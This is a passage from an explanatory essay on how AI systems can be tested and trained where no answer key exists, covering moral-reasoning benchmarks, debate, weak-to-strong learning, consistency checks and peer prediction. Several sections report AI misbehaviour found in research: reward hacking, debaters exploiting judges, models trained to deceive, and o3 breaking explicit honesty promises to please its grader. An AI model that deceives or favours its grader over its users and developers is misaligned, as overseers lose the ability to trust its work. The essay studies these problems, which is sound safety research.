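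The word "perceived" in the title matters because readers may not be able to recognise the correct answer to a moral dilemma. If they could, they would have little need for an ethicist. Their ratings may also reflect whether the advice was clear, kind or close to what they already believed. The last of these is a serious problem if most readers share a moral error. In a slave-owning society, readers would probably have rated a machine that repeated their own view above a columnist who called slavery wrong.

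Moral philosophers' judgements can't serve as the correct answers either. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers pairs of related dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even among specialists in ethics. The right answer can't depend on which case someone reads first, so some of those judgements must have been unreliable.

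Some researchers therefore test moral reasoning without scoring the conclusion. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* takes articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* on the main moral theories and asks models to rebuild the arguments. The articles serve as an answer key only for whether a model understands what philosophers have said. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) tested a program that learns how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared out. Real opinions come with no answer key, so Nowak simulated a population with known preferences, which the program recovered. This shows that the method can work out what simulated people prefer, but it doesn't establish what anyone should prefer.

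Cooper and colleagues have experts rate individual arguments. They think people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the theory it attacks. One of their examples is a joke argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

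One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critic objects that the second premise is really a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this objection between 0.95 and 1.

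The test now has 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, according to Epoch AI. It is one of three tests in the index that the same group describes in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). In an early version, GPT-5 ranked objections with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guesses, so models had learnt much of what these raters value. But one person had supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model would lose marks for identifying a flaw that this person had missed.

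### Research with and without a measurable goal

Research on AI safety includes both kinds of work, and two papers from August 2026 reached very different results. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a score to improve for each of ten *alignment failures*, which are behaviors a model's developers don't want, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

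Three to five existing tests measured each failure. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed share = (trained − untrained) / (perfect − untrained)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero. This stopped agents from scoring well by improving on only the easiest test. On a further test that the agents never saw, the top methods still beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

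For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided, so they don't treat the result as a direct contest. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. The result still shows that agents can make fast, cheap progress once someone has defined a measurable goal. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

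The second paper, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested models on a task that has no such goal, judging which of two proposals for safety research is better. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence, after the discussion, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

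Other researchers' ratings agreed with these answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun with three newer models, in which Astra scored below chance and the other two scored near it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

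The human figure is also less reliable than it seems, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions. Baig and colleagues went through recordings of the discussions to find out why. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle some of these disagreements, though those about how future AI systems will behave may have to wait until the systems exist. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, which no experiment would settle.

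### When disagreement could count as superiority

When a model disagrees with experts, the experts might have missed something. For example, in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. Professionals came to admire it because AlphaGo went on to win.

*TASTE* can't show this kind of superiority, but it can give some idea of how likely it is. Suppose the researchers are all equally accurate and make independent mistakes. By the same calculation as for GDPval's graders, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the answer key 87% of the time, and a model with better judgement than the researchers should score higher than they do. A model that scores 60% would pick the better proposal only about 64% of the time.

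The assumptions fail if researchers make the same mistakes. Suppose they all underrate some approach, so the answer key is wrong for 40% of the pairs. A perfect judge would then score 60%, the same as Fable 5. A score reliably below 50% would be especially interesting because guessing can't produce it. The model's choices would have to depend on something the experts respond to, but in the opposite direction.

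Evidence suggests that the models were mostly making ordinary errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall average was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points.

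*IdeaTaste* (2026) looks for neglected good ideas more directly. It checks whether AI agents propose the research that a scientific community later takes up, and it acknowledges that a proposal nobody took up may still have been valuable. Experts compared AI proposals that weren't taken up with human papers equally far from what the community did next. Without knowing which were which, they judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This is evidence against the AI proposals being neglected good ideas, though the experts could share their community's blind spots.

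The more convincing test is to carry out the work, as in studies that score predictions of research results. *TasteVal*, which tests experimental judgement against a baseline set by paid specialists, scores each participant by the results of the experiments they choose. The best expert attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given result (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An expert who disliked the model's choice of experiments could not have changed its score. But *TasteVal* deliberately uses tasks with quick and clear results, whereas many safety proposals address dangers from systems that nobody has built yet.

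### Conceptual research and philosophy

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the lack of an accepted answer as a central difficulty for plans to have AI do safety research. A failed experiment can expose a bad idea in empirical research. But experiments and proofs can't settle conceptual questions, such as how a future AI might behave or what would make it trustworthy. People have to judge the arguments themselves, and experts often disagree. A deceptive AI could exploit this by producing work that looks good but contains a subtle flaw.

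Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. AI doesn't have to exceed the best human thinkers, since matching them at much greater speed would already help a lot. Carlsmith also suggests starting with empirical research. If AI helps people learn how to tell whether a model is reasoning honestly, they will have better grounds for trusting its conceptual work, because they can judge its reasoning as well as its conclusions.

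Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, is more worried. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) and other essays, Dai points out that nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning good, so developers don't know what to train for. AI would then speed up technology, where results are easy to check, much more than philosophy. People could make irreversible decisions, such as which kinds of digital minds to create, before working out what matters.

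A 2024 post by Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators of the time did badly even when the rest of the picture was excellent. Mistakes in hands are easier to see than mistakes in philosophy, since anyone can count fingers. Dai's 2025 post *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* draws on cryptography, where people learnt to distrust their own new ciphers because others kept breaking them. Dai thinks philosophers have even more reason for caution, because errors in a theory of ethics are rarely so obvious.

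One reply is that people can recognise philosophical progress once someone has made it. Many philosophers used to accept that knowledge is justified true belief. Then in 1963 Edmund Gettier published three pages of counterexamples. In a simpler case of the same kind, a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good reason to believe the time it shows, and that time is correct, but only by luck, so most people would deny that she knows the time. The counterexample took centuries to affect philosophy, yet a reader can follow it in a minute. If a machine produced a hundred insights as clear as this, philosophers would notice.

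This reply works best for refutations. More than sixty years after Gettier's paper, philosophers still haven't agreed on a definition of knowledge to replace the one it refuted. Hindsight is also an imperfect test, because people who have changed their minds nearly always see the change as progress, and would do so even if they had been talked into a mistake.

A related reply is that a better argument may persuade anyone who follows it, whatever they believed before, so agreement could replace the missing answer key. Persuading random readers would prove little, because false claims also did well in the persuasion trials. It would mean more if a machine's argument won over philosophers who had spent their careers defending the opposite view, since they would know the standard objections and have had years to look for new ones. The three-way split in the 2020 survey suggests that few human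 arguments in ethics have done this. If a machine did it repeatedly, that would be good evidence that it was a better philosopher than the ones it persuaded.

The claim would cover only arguments that people can follow. Some true conclusions in ethics might depend on thousands of informal steps, each requiring a judgement that the last one was sound. Proof checkers could verify every step of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could have refereed by hand, but nobody knows how to write a similar checker for ethical arguments.

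## Testing and training without an answer key

Developers train language models in two main ways, and only one requires scoring the model's answers. In *imitation*, the model learns to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a *reward* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can surpass the best humans, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go through self-play, but it improves only at what the reward measures.

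Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common version in which the model answers each question several times. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight proofs, and a proof checker gives two of them a 1 and the other six a 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the valid proofs an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Then suppose the model writes eight answers to a moral dilemma. If the grader can't tell good reasoning from bad and gives them all the same score, the model has nothing to learn from. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to confident prose, the model learns to sound confident.

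### The verifier's law and its critics

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this dependence in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to his *verifier's law*, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five.

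Sudoku puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check. Wei points out that some tasks are the other way round. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Preparation sometimes makes checking easier. Reading a program to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, a computer can check any number of attempts.

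"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but Wei also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular if they are hard to score. These results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. Models have also improved at some of those tasks by imitation. For example, the AI that imitated prize-winning authors well enough to win over writers with MFAs was trained on those authors' books.

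John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks people overestimate how easy it is to check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, to this point. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate work to AI and reject whatever is bad, but otherwise they will accept bad work without noticing.

Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. When computer scientists say that checking is easier, as they often do, they usually mean for NP, a class of problems defined by having easily checked solutions. Wentworth gives a counterexample from outside that class, which is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. The difficulty becomes practical when someone wants to fool the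 checker. For example, a reviewer has to rule out every flaw to know that a piece of software is secure, because an attacker needs to hide only one.

One reply is that a customer can refuse any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. Another is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Someone who finds a flaw in software can prove it by using it to break in. Nobody can test an alleged flaw in a moral argument that way, so people have to judge it by reading the argument.

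### Rubrics

Where no checker exists, developers often use another model as the grader. They may give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights, and reward the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

score = Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for advice about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A doctor writes the rubric once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of answers.

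In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model on medical questions, using rubrics as the reward. It did better on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, than a model trained on a single overall grade. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the result shows that the training raises rubric scores without necessarily showing that it helps patients.

Yang and colleagues describe the scores from rubrics and model judges as proxies that become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. A model rewarded for considering opposing views might just learn to add a sentence saying that some people disagree. A rubric also can't reward a merit its author didn't think of, so a model that found a better moral argument than anyone had made before would get no extra credit for it.

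### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to help a weak grader. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each model has an incentive to point out flaws in its opponent's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them in a long argument.

Suppose one debater makes an argument with a million steps, one of which is wrong. The other debater says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. In the mathematical version, a fast judge can settle any problem in NP with one untrusted adviser, and any problem in PSPACE with two perfect debaters. Experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

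Debate works only if the honest debater can find the error. A dishonest debater might build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake that neither side can locate. Theorists have designed forms of debate meant to reduce this risk. Ethics poses a further problem, because the last remaining step may be a claim like "a short happy life is better than a long dull one", which is no easier to judge on its own.

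Experiments have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. They compared having the stronger model defend its solution alone with having a critic also argue for or against it. Adding the critic made the verdicts clearly more accurate in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

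The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so the benefit came from a single critique, not from the step-by-step narrowing that the theory relies on.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

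These figures are less impressive than they look. The debate percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, which gives a standard error of about five points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. People who start at 41% would also rise towards 50% if they lost confidence in their first answer and guessed. Weighted votes by several judges reached 65.3%.

AI judges did not benefit reliably, which matters because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 experiments that used debate in training. In one, it reduced *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). In the other, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learnt to exploit the judge.

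All these studies used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, so it could measure which debater was more persuasive but not whether the judge was right. The models were more persuasive when they defended opinions they already held, which helps the judge only if those opinions are sound.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

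Perhaps a model can learn the right lesson from a teacher who is often wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, as a stand-in for people who supervise a superhuman one. They called it *weak-to-strong generalisation* and measured

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If a teacher model is right 60% of the time, its student 75%, and a student trained on the correct answers 90%, the first student has recovered half the gap between the other two. GPT-4, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to favor its own confident answers. The results were worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

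A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learnt a great deal from text, and the teacher's answers mainly show which parts of that knowledge are wanted. Random mistakes in those answers don't give the student another rule to follow, but if the mistakes are systematic, a capable student may learn to predict what the teacher would say. Human errors in ethics are probably systematic.

Later researchers looked for ways to rely less on poor answers. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained only on easy questions, which people can answer correctly, often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. That is encouraging for science, but moral philosophers already agree on many easy cases and still draw different conclusions from them about hard ones.

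### Consistency without a teacher

A test can also detect errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. If someone turns a chess board round and swaps the colours, White's chances in the old position become Black's in the new one. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in the first position and Black a 50% chance in the second. The two numbers should be the same, so at least one is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. In general, when two numerical answers to equivalent questions differ, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference.

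In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such *consistency checks* to find positions that the chess engine Leela rated differently from their mirror images, and forecasts by GPT-4 that broke the rules of probability. Consistency checks also work in ethics. The philosophers failed one when their verdicts on a pair of dilemmas depended on which dilemma they read first.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. An engine that rated every position as even would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other but were right only 60% of the time.

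Wen and colleagues used the task to test a training method that needs no human answers. They start with a model that has learnt only to predict text and search for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", with a high value of

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets their relative importance. The search typically begins with eight random labels and changes or adds one at a time. It keeps every change that raises U and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally accepts one that lowers it. The model then trains on the labels it has produced.

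This method scored 80% on the blog posts, the same as training on the correct answers. The model could already recognise subtle differences in how men and women wrote, and prompting it with the inaccurate human labels did not bring out all of that ability. The five annotators did not represent the best human performance, so a practised expert might have come closer to the method's score. On questions about common misconceptions, the method scored 90.9% and training on correct answers scored 92.0%. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on rewards derived this way. On average it matched a version trained on the company's human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

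To find the method's limits, researchers tested it on an arbitrary rule that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model rates poems.

So the method can bring out a concept the model has already learnt and apply it more accurately than people do, but it can't show that the concept is right. If most of the writing a model learnt from shares a moral mistake, labels that repeat the mistake may well predict each other better than labels that correct it.

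### Peer prediction

Economists have studied a related problem for decades, namely how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Their solution, *peer prediction*, pays each person according to how well their report helps to predict what others report. In January 2026 Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The model that supplied the clue earns

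score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the clue raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If a misleading clue lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is ln 0.5, or −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under certain assumptions, which means no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. The simplest version of the proof assumes all the models share background beliefs. A second version allows different beliefs if the group is large and varied enough.

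In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that estimated the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters was less effective. In other tests, AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. This is possibly because a weak model can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the clue, and a bad clue makes its prediction worse than it would a stronger model's.

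Qiu and colleagues argue that the method can reward more than agreement with the majority, because someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong. A correct answer can therefore be informative even when it is unusual. They found that the method could work with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. But in one experiment with a larger predicting model, deceptive models received more reward than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A mistake that every model shares would be even harder to catch, because repeating it helps predict the other models' answers.

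The results also varied greatly between subjects. The correlation between average scores and actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked worst in some of the subjects most similar to those with no answer key.

### Planted answers and unsolved questions

Researchers who have no answer key can build one into simulated data, as Nowak did with the simulated population in the study of humanitarian aid. The simulated participants gave 104 million responses, and the program passed all 16 checks that Nowak had specified in advance. It ranked seven moral criteria in the correct order of importance and partly recovered hidden groups of people with different values.

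Such a test can expose a faulty method with little effort, since a program that can't recover planted preferences is unlikely to recover real ones. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because real people may not reason in any of the ways Nowak simulated. The real study will also have only several thousand comparisons for each group of participants. Nobody had run the program on real data by November 2026.

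Another approach is to collect questions that people want answered. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions chosen from about three million unanswered ones on the Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology. These questions have no answer key, so someone has to judge the models' answers. To reduce the work for human experts, the researchers built *validators*, in which AI models repeatedly check an answer for errors.

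In a test, the validators judged 500 answers to very hard exam questions with known solutions. Only 65 of the answers were correct. The validator with the highest *precision*, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 (40%) were correct. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time. Different validators also rated different models as best, and simple validators favoured answers from their own model family.

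The best model at the time had answers accepted for 15% of the unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had an accepted answer. Experts were able to check 91 of these and found correct answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist. Newer models would presumably solve more of the questions. But Nie and colleagues kept only questions that AI graders considered to have an objective, verifiable answer, which rules out most of ethics.

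### Models that side with their grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that reinforcement learning can train a model to prioritise its grader's verdict over what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task properly.

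The researchers therefore separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learnt that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learnt the reverse. Both then faced tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

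They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version often mentioned the conflict in its written reasoning and still did what it thought the grader wanted. Preferences about programming style showed a similar trend on average across 14 tests, although its strength varied. To check the method against known answers, the researchers trained three other models, each to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The versions of o3 tested were not the ones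 the public used, so the percentages don't describe a released product.

A model's tendency to seek its grader's approval does little harm if the grader is a proof checker, because only a valid proof will pass. If the grader is fallible but some outside check exists, developers can at least discover the problem. For example, laboratory tests can show that a protein the graders rated highly does not bind. In ethics, the graders' opinion is often the only standard available. A model that tells them what they want to hear then scores at least as well on every test as one with good judgement, and no later measurement distinguishes the two. Such a model might even have better moral judgement than its graders and not show it, because disagreeing with them would lower its score.

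Further training may not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a reward-seeking model correctly guesses the grader's preferences, it already earns a high reward, so training has nothing to correct.

### How far the validation carries over

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from questions with known answers, because nobody can measure a method's accuracy without an answer key. The researchers hid the answers from the models, then used them to score the results. But a method may work on mathematics for reasons that don't apply to ethics.

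*UQ* gives an example of how performance can change. The two best validators had a precision of 31% and 40% on exam questions, but only 11% of the accepted answers that experts could check on unsolved questions were correct. The validator needn't have become any worse. The one with 40% precision accepted about 25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If only 3% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct, the same rates would give a precision of

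(0.03 × 0.25) / (0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.055) = 12%

A validator therefore becomes less trustworthy as questions get harder, even if its error rates stay the same, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know this had happened.

A new kind of model can also invalidate an evaluation method. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes AI judges that compare models by how they solved questions that all of them got right. The judges' estimates for models from late 2025 and early 2026 agreed well with results on harder questions that the judges hadn't seen. But when the researchers repeated the test for earlier periods, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Results on the harder questions revealed this mistake, but in ethics there would have been no harder questions with known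 answers to check against.

Researchers could measure part of the risk by holding back whole subjects instead of individual questions. They could develop a method on mathematics and physics, then test it on history and law, using only questions that documents or statutes settle. If its accuracy falls as the subjects become less formal, as it did for peer prediction, it will probably be lower still on moral questions. If its accuracy stays the same, researchers would have some reason to trust the method in ethics, though the move to ethics would still be the largest step and would remain untested.
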